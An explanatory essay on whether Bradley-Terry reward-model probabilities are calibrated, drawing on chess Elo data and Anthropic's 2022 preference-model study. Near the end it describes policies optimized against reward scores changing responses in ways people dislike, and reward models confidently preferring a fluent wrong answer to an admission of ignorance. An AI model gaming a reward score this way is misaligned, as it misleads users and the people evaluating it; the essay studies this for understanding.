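# Is the sigmoid of a reward margin a calibrated probability of human preference?

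## The Bradley-Terry model, log loss and what calibration means

A pairwise comparison records which of two items somebody preferred, such as two wines, two school essays or two chatbot answers. Statistical models of these comparisons usually give each item a single numerical score and predict each outcome from the difference between two scores. The best known, the Bradley-Terry model, uses an S-shaped curve called the sigmoid to turn that difference into a number between 0 and 1. Read as a probability, 0.77 for A over B means that people prefer A to B 77 times in 100. The actual frequency can differ from this even when the model picks the right winner nearly every time.

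*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists applications of the model including chess, where it began, journal citations, animal behaviour and university rankings. Much of the present interest comes from language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the training method of that name in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of its responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher reward scores. The reward model is usually a Bradley-Terry model whose scores come from a neural network.

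### Scores, margins and the sigmoid

In the model's oldest form every item has a positive strength, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is A's share of the two strengths taken together:

P(A over B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

With strengths of 3 and 1, people prefer A three times in four. Reward models work with the logarithm of the strength, which can take any value, positive or negative. Write r_A for the logarithm of A's strength and r_B for that of B's. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A), as Lambert does, leaves

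P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r_A − r_B

The difference d is the reward margin, and the function on the right is the sigmoid. Suppose one response to a prompt has a reward score of 2.0 and another has 0.8. The margin is 1.2 and exp(−1.2) is 0.301, so the probability that the first response is preferred is 1/1.301, or 0.77. For the other response, the margin is −1.2 and the probability is 0.23. A margin of zero gives 0.5. Each extra unit of margin multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, but adds less to the probability as the curve flattens.

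Developers add a small layer to a language model so that it can score responses that nobody has compared. The layer outputs one number for a prompt and a response together. The formula uses only the margin between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any prediction.

For some purposes the probabilities do not have to be right. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to put responses in the correct order, which any increasing transformation of the true reward does. Doubling every score, for example, changes neither the ranking nor the accuracy, which is the share of comparisons in which people prefer the higher-scored response. But it turns the margin of 1.2 into 2.4 and the probability of 0.77 into 0.92. At most one of those probabilities can match how often people choose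 the response, and accuracy can't show which because it is the same for both.

Someone who only wants the best of several responses can ignore the difference, but it matters wherever a method uses the number as a probability. For example, in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) use the predicted probabilities to calculate how much information an annotator's answer about a pair would carry, then choose the next pair to show based on the result.

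### Where the curve comes from

The underlying idea comes from the American psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Thurstone started from the fact that an observer who compares the same two handwriting samples on different occasions gives different answers. He explained this by supposing that each sample produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer picks the sample with the higher impression at that moment. He assumed that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, so Thurstone's model uses the cumulative normal curve to turn a margin into a probability.

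The ratio formula came from chess. In the 1920s, tournament organisers had each player meet every other player a fixed number of times and ranked them by games won. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo described this practice at the start of a paper published in English as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001). He instead gave every player a strength and chose the strengths that made the observed results most probable. Bibliographies date the original paper to 1928 or 1929. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, calls it far ahead of its time. The field was then mostly inactive for about 25 years, until Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently found the same model in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula from an axiom about choice. The axiom implies that removing some options leaves the relative odds of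 the rest unchanged.

Luce derived the formula without assuming that impressions fluctuate, as Thurstone had. The economist Kenneth Train credits A. A. J. Marley with showing that Thurstone's approach leads to the same formula if the noise follows a different distribution, now called the Gumbel. Its curve is roughly bell-shaped but lopsided, with a long right tail.

Let a = exp(r_A) and b = exp(r_B), and let the probability that the impression of A falls below x be exp(−a·exp(−x)), with b in place of a for B. The observer prefers A when the impression of B falls below that of A. So take the density of A's impression at x, which is a·exp(−x)·exp(−a·exp(−x)), multiply it by the probability that B's impression lies below x, and add up over every x. The product is

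a·exp(−x)·exp(−(a+b)·exp(−x))

If the factor in front were a+b, this would be the density of a Gumbel variable with strength a+b, and it would integrate to 1 over all x. The factor is a, so the integral is a/(a+b), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Hamilton and colleagues relay a 1967 argument by W. A. Thompson and J. Singh for why an impression might have Gumbel noise. Suppose each impression is produced by very many small stimuli. The impression tends towards a normal distribution if it is the average of those stimuli and, for many common kinds of stimulus, towards a Gumbel distribution if it is the largest of them. Neither account is based on observations of the stimuli, and Thurstone conceded that his own psychological scale was "at best an artificial construct".

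The two curves usually fit data about equally well. Hamilton and colleagues say so, and *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) cites a 1992 paper by Hal Stern for the same point. The curves agree less for lopsided pairs. If they are scaled so that some margin gives 80% on both, three times that margin gives 98.5% on the sigmoid and 99.4% on the normal curve, so the expected upset rates are 1.5% and 0.6%. A modest sample would not reveal this difference, but it matters to anyone who relies on very confident predictions.

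Hamilton and colleagues collect about twenty derivations of the Bradley-Terry model, from maximum entropy to playground games. Having so many derivations helps explain the model's popularity, but it isn't evidence that people choose between two chatbot answers as the model describes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating the model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process.

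### Why log loss pulls the margin to the log-odds

Developers fit the scores by minimising log loss. For a single comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the recorded label. If the model predicts 0.77 for A, the loss is 0.26 if the label favours A and 1.46 if it favours B. Minimising the total loss over a dataset finds the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. This is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences.

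Take one pair, and suppose that people prefer A to B with true probability p. Write q for the model's prediction, the sigmoid of d. A share p of the labels costs −ln q each and the remaining 1 − p costs −ln(1 − q) each, so the expected loss is

L(d) = −p·ln q − (1 − p)·ln(1 − q)

The slope of the sigmoid at d is q(1 − q). By the chain rule, −ln q therefore has slope −(1 − q) and −ln(1 − q) has slope q. Putting these together,

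L′(d) = −p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = q − p

The slope of the loss with respect to the margin d is q − p, the predicted probability minus the true one, so changing the margin to move q toward p reduces the loss. The slope is zero only where q = p, and solving 1/(1 + exp(−d)) = p for d gives d = ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds. The second derivative, q(1 − q), is always positive, so this point is the only minimum.

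For p = 0.8 the best margin is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.386. Other margins cost more:

| Margin d | Prediction q | Expected log loss when p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.847 | 0.70 | 0.526 |
| 1.386 | 0.80 | 0.500 |
| 2.197 | 0.90 | 0.545 |
| 4.595 | 0.99 | 0.929 |

Even the best prediction has an average loss of 0.500, because one label in five contradicts the majority preference whatever the score. The losses in the table are also asymmetric. Predicting 0.99 gives a much higher average loss than predicting 0.50, because each contrary label has a loss of 4.6 at 0.99.

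A loss with this property, whose expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probability, is called a proper loss. Lambert points out that maximising the average probability given to the recorded label is a different objective from maximising its average logarithm. If the true probability is p = 0.8 and the model reports q, the average probability is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.6q. This is 0.68 when the model reports the true value of 0.8, but 0.80 when it reports 1. Training on that objective would therefore push every margin towards infinity in the direction of the majority. Log loss is the standard proper loss for reward models, though there are others, such as the squared difference between prediction and label.

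### From one pair to a trained model

The derivation concerns a single pair whose margin can vary freely. A real reward model uses one set of parameters for all pairs and learns from a finite number of labels. Its probabilities are correct on every pair only if scores exist whose differences equal the true log-odds, the network is flexible enough to produce those scores, and there is enough data to learn them.

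The data matter because training uses labels rather than the true probability p. If p is 0.8 for a pair with ten labels, there is about an 11% chance that all ten favour A, and then no finite margin minimises the loss on that pair. Hamilton and colleagues guarantee finite scores with the classical assumption that, however the items are split into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other at least once. Collections of chatbot comparisons rarely come close to meeting this condition, because most responses appear in very few comparisons. Their margins stay finite mainly because the network shares its parameters across prompts, so labels on similar responses can push the margins in opposite directions. Developers also stop training early, and Lambert reports that the most common practice is a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

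Flexibility is less of a concern with large networks, but a network that represents two responses in almost the same way must still give them almost the same score, whatever the labels. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the source of the rejected response also determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. That response may come from the same language model as the chosen one, an earlier version of that model, a deliberately adversarial generator or human writers.

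The requirement on the log-odds is different because neither more data nor a bigger network can fix a violation of it. If log-odds are differences of scores, the odds along a chain must multiply. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.80 and B to C with probability 0.80. Both odds are 4 to 1, so the odds of A over C must be 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. But people's actual preferences may not follow this rule. If they prefer A to C with probability 0.85, no three scores can reproduce all three probabilities.

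What does log loss do with such people? Give it unlimited data, equally divided among the three pairs. The best scores put ln 3 between A and B and another ln 3 between B and C, and the fitted probabilities come out as follows:

| Pair | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| B over C | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| A over C | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Every prediction is off by five percentage points, some too high and some too low, but each item's total is exactly right. For example, A's two true probabilities add up to 1.65, and so do its two fitted ones. A fitted Bradley-Terry model always matches each item's expected wins to its observed wins, which Hamilton and colleagues call the retrodictive criterion. This is a much weaker guarantee than correct probabilities for each pair.

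The multiplication rule can fail when some items provoke more varied reactions than others. Thurstone's law in its full form divides the difference between two scale values by a spread that depends on both items, so the same difference can yield different probabilities for different pairs. Thurstone obtained a single curve only in his simplest case, where all items have equal spread, and he warned against assuming equal spread without an experimental test. The Gumbel derivation also assumes equal spread. Lecture notes from EPFL state the result for two variables with the same scale parameter.

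### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if, among all the pairs where it predicts that people will prefer the first response with probability q, they do prefer it in a fraction q of them. Similarly, weather forecasts are calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for other percentages. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition from such forecasts to predicted rankings of several items, with pairwise comparison as the two-item case.

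No dataset contains many pairs with a prediction of exactly 0.7312, so in practice one groups the predictions into bins. For each bin one computes the average prediction and the observed share of cases in which people preferred the first response. A reliability diagram plots the observed share against the average prediction. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal on the right-hand side of the diagram, where predictions exceed 0.5, are a sign of overconfidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number: it is the average distance between prediction and observed share, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin. Here is an invented test set of 1,000 pairs:

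| Average prediction | Pairs | Share preferring the first response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 500 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.061. This average doesn't show that the gap grows with confidence, but the diagram would.

ECE is also biased upward in small samples because it uses absolute gaps, so chance deviations in different bins cannot cancel. If a perfectly calibrated model has a bin of 25 pairs whose true probability is 0.7, the observed share will by chance miss 0.7 by about seven percentage points on average. With 2,500 pairs, the average miss falls to 0.7 points. An ECE of 0.05 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many pairs it was computed from.

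Even with unlimited data, a bad model can have a low ECE. For example, if the order of the two responses is random, a model that outputs 0.5 for every pair has an ECE of zero, because people prefer the first response half the time. The model is calibrated, but it cannot distinguish a good response from a bad one.

Even a model that ranks responses can be calibrated on average and still give the wrong probability for every pair. For example, a model might output 0.7 for every pair in a dataset where the true probability is 0.6 for half the pairs and 0.8 for the other half. The observed share is 0.7, which matches the output. Thies and colleagues give a similar example in which two groups of days each get a 0.3 forecast of rain. The true frequencies are 0.2 in one group and 0.4 in the other, perhaps because the seasons differ, but the forecast looks perfect when the groups are pooled. In preference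 data, the hidden groups could be topics, languages or styles of answer. One can look for such errors by collecting many labels on the same pair, or by measuring calibration within each group, if one has thought of the right groups.

Log loss responds to both failures. A constant prediction of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.693. In the mixed dataset, predicting 0.7 for every pair has an expected loss of 0.611, against 0.587 for a model that predicts 0.6 and 0.8 for the pairs where those are the true probabilities. Log loss alone is hard to interpret because nobody knows the lowest achievable value for a given dataset, which depends on how divided people are. A loss of 0.611 might come from a poor model of clear preferences or a perfect model of divided ones. It is sensible to report log loss, calibration and accuracy together.

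Listing the winner first in every pair also invalidates a calibration test. Preference datasets usually store pairs this way, as a "chosen" response followed by a "rejected" one. The order is harmless in training, because the log loss of a comparison is the same whichever response comes first, but in a calibration test it means that the first response always wins. Suppose a perfect model is tested on 100 pairs in which people prefer one response with probability 0.8. The favourite wins in about 80 pairs, where the model's prediction for the winner is 0.8, and loses in the other 20, where the prediction for the winner is 0.2. The observed share of wins for the first response is 1 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. An overconfident model that outputs 0.99 for each favourite would get 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99 ≈ 0.21, so the test would rank it above the perfect model.

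The order must not depend on the label. Zhou and Biyik use a suitable format, in which a query fixes the two items in advance and the label is 1 or 0 according to whether the annotator prefers the first. Random order works. So does putting the response with the higher reward score first, since the model assigns the scores without sight of the test labels; all predictions then lie between 0.5 and 1. (How the annotator sees the two responses is a separate matter. In his experiments on judgment Thurstone described presenting pairs in counter-balanced order, which keeps a habit of favouring the first item from distorting the proportions.)

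### Whose preference the probability describes

All of this assumes a true probability p. But "the probability that people prefer A" has at least three meanings, and the same sigmoid is used for each.

The probability can describe one person who answers the same question many times. This is the basic case in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, where a single observer compares each pair often enough to yield a proportion. Zhou and Biyik similarly suppose that an annotator noisily follows an internal reward function. Under this reading, a probability near 0.5 means that the person chooses each option about half the time.

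It can also describe a randomly drawn annotator who answers once. Thurstone treated this as an extension that needed an additional assumption. For one observer, he could define the scale so that the impressions were normally distributed, but whether a group's impressions are normally distributed is an empirical question. He thought the assumption was safe as long as the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices" for or against particular features of a specimen. Annotators who judge chatbot answers on politics or tone may well be split like that. If they are, the probability can be near 0.5 even if no annotator would ever change their answer.

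It can also describe the label in a given dataset. That label may differ from a person's preference because it also depends on the written instructions, the selection of annotators, misclicks and any rule for merging several votes into one. It may not come from a layperson's taste at all: *From Approximation to Emergence* lists expert raters, AI feedback and automatic task checks among the possible sources.

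Suppose 70% of annotators always prefer A and 30% always prefer B. The probability of choosing A is 1 or 0 for any one person and 0.7 for a random annotator. If the dataset stores the majority vote of three annotators, the probability that the label favours A is 0.784. A reward model that fits those labels perfectly will have a margin of 1.29, compared with 0.85 if it fits the labels of single annotators. Both margins are correct, the first for majority votes and the second for individual choices.

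Now consider a second population, in which every annotator chooses A with probability 0.7 on each occasion. The share of votes for A is 0.7 in both populations, so one label per annotator cannot distinguish them, however many annotators there are. Asking each annotator the same question twice can distinguish them, because everyone in the divided population repeats their first answer, while the two answers agree 58% of the time in the second population.

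Researchers who write about calibration aim at different quantities. According to Thies and colleagues, Halpern and colleagues (2025) train a group of reward functions so that their combined prediction matches the distribution of annotators' answers. This is calibration in the random-annotator sense. An ordinary test on held-out comparisons checks agreement with the stored labels, and a model can pass it without matching any individual's behaviour.

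None of the three is the probability that A is the better response. Thurstone states in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that the proportions in his law are not proportions of correct judgments. An experimenter can use a scale to check who judged weights correctly, but there is no such external measure for handwriting or prose, so the proportions only record how often judgments agree. If 77% of annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, 0.77 is the calibrated prediction.

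## Chess ratings and the choice of zero and unit

A chess game has a result that nobody disputes, unlike a comparison of two pieces of prose. Chess federations have recorded these results for decades, along with both players' ratings, and statisticians have used the records to check forecasts based on rating differences against millions of games.

The ratings come from a system that the physicist Arpad Elo began to develop in 1959. The United States Chess Federation adopted it in 1960 and the World Chess Federation, FIDE, followed in 1970. As Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, describes it, differences in rating convert into scoring probabilities and back again. In the logistic version, a player whose rating is D points above the opponent's has an expected score of

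E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For D = 200, the power of ten is 0.316 and the expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76. For D = 400, the expected score is 1/1.1, or 0.91. According to ChessBase India's *The origin and accuracy of Elo rating*, Elo originally assumed that playing strength was normally distributed. FIDE's official table is close to the normal curve, with expected scores of 76% at 200 points and 92% at 400.

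After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (score − E), where E is the expected score and K is a constant that FIDE sets at 40 for new players and 10 for the strongest established ones. With the logistic formula, the slope of that game's log loss with respect to the margin is E minus the score, so each update is a small gradient descent step on that loss.

A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, so E is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. The gap between E and the probability of a win is large among strong players. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* (Berg) fitted a formula for the frequency of draws to about 2.1 million games between players rated 2000 or more. The formula predicts a draw in 31% of games when a 2500-rated player has white against a 2300-rated player. If E is 0.76 for the stronger player, that player wins 61% of the games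 and loses 9%. The odds of a win against a loss are then about 7 to 1, while the ratio of the two players' expected scores is only 3.16 to 1.

Log loss can handle draws if they are labeled 0.5, and the average score then minimizes it. Calibration in chess therefore means that predicted scores match average scores. Other models give ties their own probability. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Paired comparison model* describes Rao and Kupper's model, which adds a threshold of perception below which a judge reports no preference.

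### Why no number of games fixes the zero

Add the same number c to every rating. The difference between players A and B becomes

(R_A + c) − (R_B + c) = R_A − R_B

Adding a constant c to every rating leaves each rating difference D unchanged, and therefore every expected score. The probability of any set of results depends on the ratings only through these differences, so the results cannot provide evidence for one value of c over another.

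If every pair has a prediction, the predictions determine the ratings up to an added constant. Suppose two lists of ratings, R and S, give the same expected score for every pair. The formula always increases with D, so equal predictions require equal differences, R_A − R_B = S_A − S_B. Rearranging gives S_A − R_A = S_B − R_B. This holds for every pair, so S is R plus a constant. Statisticians call a quantity identified if the choice probabilities alone determine it. Rating differences are identified here, but the zero is not, so even unlimited data could not determine it.

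Somebody therefore has to choose the zero. The United States Chess Federation chose 1500 as the rating of an average club player. Statisticians more often make the scores add up to zero or set one competitor's score to zero. *ROC Analysis for Paired Comparison Data* (2022) gives both conventions. Elo compared his scale with the decibel scale, which also lacks reproducible fixed points such as a thermometer's ice and steam points.

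Game results alone can't settle arguments about rating inflation, because a uniform drift leaves every rating difference unchanged. If every rating fell by 50 points, the predictions would be exactly as good as before. Jeff Sonas, a statistician who advises FIDE, thinks that ratings have drifted downwards. He points out in *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) that the number of players rated 2200 or higher stayed between 20,000 and 21,000 on every January list from 2010, while the lower ranks grew enormously. That is evidence of deflation only if so many new players should have produced more masters. Course notes from the University at Buffalo instead describe ratings at the high end as remarkably stable from the late 1970s until at least 2011–2015.

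### The 400-point unit

The 400 in the formula is also a convention. A federation could double every rating and replace 400 with 800 without changing any forecast. But doubling the ratings while keeping the 400 would make the forecasts more extreme, just as doubling reward scores does. Once the formula is fixed, game results determine how far apart the ratings should be.

To convert rating points into the margins of a reward model, rewrite the power of ten as a power of e:

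10^(−D/400) = exp(−D × ln 10 / 400)

The Elo formula has 10^(−D/400) where the sigmoid has exp(−d), with D the rating difference and d the reward margin, so d = D × ln 10 / 400. One unit of margin is 400/ln 10, or about 174 rating points.

| Rating difference D | Margin d | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 174 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 1.15 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

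A reward margin of 1.2, for example, is the equivalent of 208 rating points.

### Pools that never meet

If the players of two countries only ever play their compatriots, adding 300 points to every rating in one country does not change the forecast for any game that takes place. Each country has its own arbitrary zero, so if a player in each country is rated 1800, that is no reason to expect an even game between them.

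Only the offset between the two zeros is missing, and we can estimate it from a few games between the two countries. Suppose players from the first country score 75 points in 100 games against players from the second with the same ratings. The log-odds are ln 3, or 1.10, so the first country's ratings need an extra 191 points. If there are no draws, the standard error is about 40 points. With 12 wins out of 16, the estimate would be the same, but the standard error would be about 100 points. If one country's players won every game, no finite offset would fit best. The condition in Hamilton and colleagues rules out this problem.

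The estimate also depends on which players travel. If the few who play abroad happen to have ratings that are 100 points too high, the estimate will be off by 100 points for everyone else in their country.

International tournaments provide such links in practice. Elo wrote that the players from national federations who took part in FIDE events made it possible to extend the system to the whole world. Chess programs are a harder case. Berg also analysed nearly 100,000 games between programs with ratings from 2,901 to 3,496. However many games the programs play against each other, those games cannot show how far a 3,400-rated program is above a 2,800-rated person. (Reward models have the same difficulty, since each prompt can be a separate pool.)

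*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) rates AI agents and human professionals on the same scale. The benchmark consists of 240 freelance projects, each with the work that a professional delivered. Evaluators compare the agents' work with each other's and with the professional's. The researchers set the human baseline at 1,000 and let 400 points stand for odds of 10 to 1. Both numbers are choices, as in chess. At the benchmark's release, the best agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects. If this is treated as a winning probability, the agent's odds are 1 to 39, which puts it 636 points below the baseline. Its rating would be 364 on this scale and −636 on one that put the human at zero, but the forecast would be the same.

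### Predicted and actual scores

Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, compared FIDE's table with 1.54 million games played between October 2007 and August 2010, which was nearly every game that FIDE used for its ratings in that period. The higher-rated players scored less than the table predicted:

| Rating difference | Games | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 4,642 | 73% | 70% |
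| 240 | 3,180 | 80% | 76% |
| 400 | 836 | 92% | 88.2% |

An average over 836 games varies by about one percentage point by chance, so the shortfall of nearly four points in the last row is unlikely to be luck. Part of the shortfall comes from FIDE's choice of curve, since the logistic formula gives a lower prediction of 91%.

Sonas found that multiplying each rating difference by 5/6 made the curve fit the results well almost everywhere. A 400-point lead then counts as 333 points, for which the logistic formula gives 87%. This is the same as dividing the margin by 1.2 before applying the sigmoid. In machine learning the divisor is called the temperature, and a temperature above 1 makes predictions less extreme. The ratings put players in a sensible order, but the gaps between them were too large for the formula.

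In the most lopsided games, favourites scored more than expected instead. FIDE treated any difference above 400 points as exactly 400, so the expected score never exceeded 92%, but players with a lead of 700 points or more scored 98% to 100%. One reader of the article suggested that this rule might explain the whole problem, since favourites who beat the 92% cap gained points they should not have. Sonas's later figures make this less likely. In games with a gap of at least 412 points, favourites rated below 2400 averaged 92% or less in every period he examined, so the cap didn't give them surplus points on average.

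In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, Milvang (2024) recalls that results in his earlier analysis of 53,305 tournaments from 2010 to 2014 also departed from the probabilities in FIDE's table.

The gap then widened. In the five years of games before Sonas's 2024 report, players with a 200-point lead scored 68%, compared with 76% in the table. On the logistic curve, 68% corresponds to a lead of 131 points. Players rated near 1000 scored 19% against opponents rated near 1400, more than twice the predicted 8%. Sonas estimated that for players rated between 1000 and 2000, the real differences in strength were about 60% of the published rating differences. Correcting for this would mean dividing the published differences by a temperature of about 1.67.

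He stressed that no group as a whole was overrated. Players rated 1500 to 1700 did worse than predicted against weaker opponents and better than predicted against stronger ones, as would happen if the whole scale were stretched.

Berg's regressions suggest that using the sigmoid does not inevitably stretch ratings. Human favourites scored less than the logistic formula predicted, which means the human ratings were too spread out for the formula. Favourites among the chess programs scored more than predicted, so the programs' ratings were too close together.

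Berg also measured an error that a test on pooled games can miss. White, who moves first, scores about four percentage points more than the formula predicts, and Black scores about four less. White's advantage is worth 35 rating points. If the order in which the data lists the two players is unrelated to colour, these errors cancel and the predictions look calibrated.

### Would a different curve help?

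Sonas considered changing the curve in FIDE's table and concluded that it wouldn't help. In 2002 he had recommended replacing the S-curve with a straight line, but he later attributed this to having studied only the strongest players. When he limited his 2011 data to games between players rated at least 2200, which excluded more than 80% of the games, he again saw a straight line.

The statistician Hal Stern studied the choice of curve more generally in *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models*. He starts from a contest in which two players score points at random times, each at their own rate, and the first to reach r points wins. If r is 1, a player's probability of winning is their rate divided by the sum of both rates, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. As r grows without limit, the model approaches Thurstone's normal curve.

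Hamilton and colleagues say the two curves usually fit about equally well, and they cite Stern's later paper, *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992).

If the logistic and normal curves are both scaled so that a 200-point lead gives an expected score of 76%, a 400-point lead gives 90.9% on the logistic curve and 92.1% on the normal one. Distinguishing the two by two standard errors takes about 2,200 games without draws, all at a gap of exactly 400 points. FIDE has enough games if we pool those with similar rating gaps, but a study with a few hundred comparisons is too small.

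Even the large sample can distinguish the logistic curve from the normal curve only if the ratings are correctly spaced. Stretching the ratings by 7% raises the logistic prediction at 400 points to about 92.1%, which matches the normal curve's prediction. Sonas's two estimates imply that FIDE's ratings were stretched by 20% in 2011 and by about 67% in the later data. At these gaps, the spacing error was much larger than any error from choosing the wrong curve.

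### What FIDE changed

Some of the shortfall would occur even with a perfect curve, because a rating is an estimate. Suppose two players are equally strong, but one is rated 200 points higher after a lucky run. The table predicts that the higher-rated player will score 76%, but the true expected score is 50%. Every sample of 200-point gaps includes such pairs, and they lower the favourites' average score.

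Sonas mainly blamed the ratings that newcomers received after their first few games, which he found too spread out. Between 2010 and 2013, players who started between 1100 and 1199 gained 22 points on average in their next 15 games, while those who started above 2000 tended to lose points. The two effects roughly balanced. From 2015, many more players entered at the bottom, and the most common starting ratings were between 1000 and 1199. These newcomers were underrated and took points from established players, who then took points from others.

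In March 2024, FIDE raised every rating below 2000 by 40% of its distance from 2000, so that 1000 became 1400 and 1500 became 1700. Unlike a shift of the zero, this changed predictions. Before the change, a player rated 1600 had a 400-point lead over one rated 1200 and an expected score of 0.91 under the logistic formula. Afterward, their ratings were 1760 and 1520, and the stronger player's expected score was 0.80.

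FIDE also raised the minimum rating from 1000 to 1400 and began to add two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents when calculating a first rating. The draws pull extreme first ratings towards the middle, which matters most when a newcomer has played few games. The 400-point cap, which since 2022 had applied to only one game per player in each tournament, again covers every game. Sonas defended this with results from 2022 and 2023, when even favourites rated 2400 or more scored only 92.1% in games with gaps of 412 points or more.

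Sonas tested the reform by recalculating ratings as if FIDE had introduced it in January 2022 and then predicting the games of the next two years. The reform removed about two-thirds of the gap between predicted and actual scores. He attributed the rest mainly to players rated 2000 or higher, whose ratings the compression did not change.

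## Anthropic's 2022 preference models, calibrated on test data and overconfident after optimization

FIDE could correct much of the stretch in its ratings by changing its rules. Reward scores also have a further problem, because margins that predict people's choices can stop predicting them once developers use the scores to train a language model. That model, called the policy, changes its responses in whatever way raises the score, which may include ways that people dislike.

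In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that the sigmoid of the reward margin closely matched crowdworkers' choices on held-out comparisons. After they optimized policies against the reward scores, the scores predicted a larger improvement than the crowdworkers' choices showed.

### The test on held-out comparisons

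Crowdworkers chatted with language models, most of which had 52 billion parameters, and saw two possible responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with a text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which then counted as the worse one. The main dataset had about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

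At one stage, about 20 workers produced some 80% of the data behind these labels, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with workers' choices only about 63% of the time. The researchers also discarded every comparison in which a worker reported the weakest available strength of preference. Suppose 50 workers in 100 clearly prefer A, 20 clearly prefer B and the other 30 have almost no preference. The recorded labels then favour A 71% of the time. If the 30 had to choose and split evenly, the share would be 65%. A model calibrated to the recorded labels would therefore be overconfident when everyone has to choose.

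The team trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. They trained each model first on ordinary text, then on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and finally on a single pass through the human comparisons. To have enough pairs for a calibration test, they held out 35% of the main dataset, about 49,000 comparisons, instead of their usual 5%.

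For each held-out pair, Anthropic's researchers computed the margin between the two responses' scores and checked whether the worker had chosen the higher-scored one. They plotted how often workers had done so against the margin, beside the sigmoid that a calibrated model should follow. The sigmoid gives an accuracy of 62% at a margin of 0.5, 73% at 1, 88% at 2 and 95% at 3. The researchers ordered each pair by score alone, which avoids the mistake of listing the worker's choice first.

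Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated. Those trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident, meaning workers chose the higher-scored response somewhat more often than the sigmoid predicted. A temperature slightly below 1 would reduce that error.

A formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness results gives an accuracy of only about 72% for the largest model. A calibrated model's average predicted probability for the higher-scored response equals its accuracy, so that average must also have been about 72%. Large margins were therefore in the minority, and the test provides less evidence about calibration at those margins.

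### Trusting the score as a reward

Bai and colleagues considered the result important because they were about to use the scores as rewards. They reasoned that if a margin gives the true probability of preference, a policy that reliably earns a certain reward should beat a reference model at a predictable rate. For example, a policy whose responses score 1 point higher than the reference model's should win 73% of comparisons.

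They attached three conditions to this: the policy's users must resemble the crowdworkers, the responses must resemble those in the training data, and the scores must lie within the range that the calibration test covered.

Even then, a policy's average reward doesn't determine how often it wins. Suppose its reward margin over the reference model is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, and both margins are exactly right. The average margin is 1, but people prefer the policy's response 50% of the time on the first half and 88% on the second, or 69% overall. The sigmoid flattens as the margin grows, so a large margin on one prompt can't fully make up for a small one on another.

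Accuracy also fell when both responses in a pair scored highly. Bai and colleagues give several reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the dataset contains few of them, and two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores. The last reason would lower accuracy even in a perfectly calibrated model, whose predictions for such pairs would be close to 50%. Lower accuracy is therefore a sign of miscalibration only if it is below what the sigmoid predicts. The researchers do conclude that their models became less calibrated at higher scores, which they attribute to a lack of data there.

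Anthropic also tested the reward models on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, for which researchers had decided the right answers in advance. The models got 86% right, compared with a reported human average of 75%, but they were confidently wrong on three examples. In each, one response admitted ignorance and the other was thorough, well written and misleading. In the worst case, a user asked how American presidential elections work, and the models strongly preferred an answer that put the total number of electors at 270 (it is 538) to the admission of ignorance.

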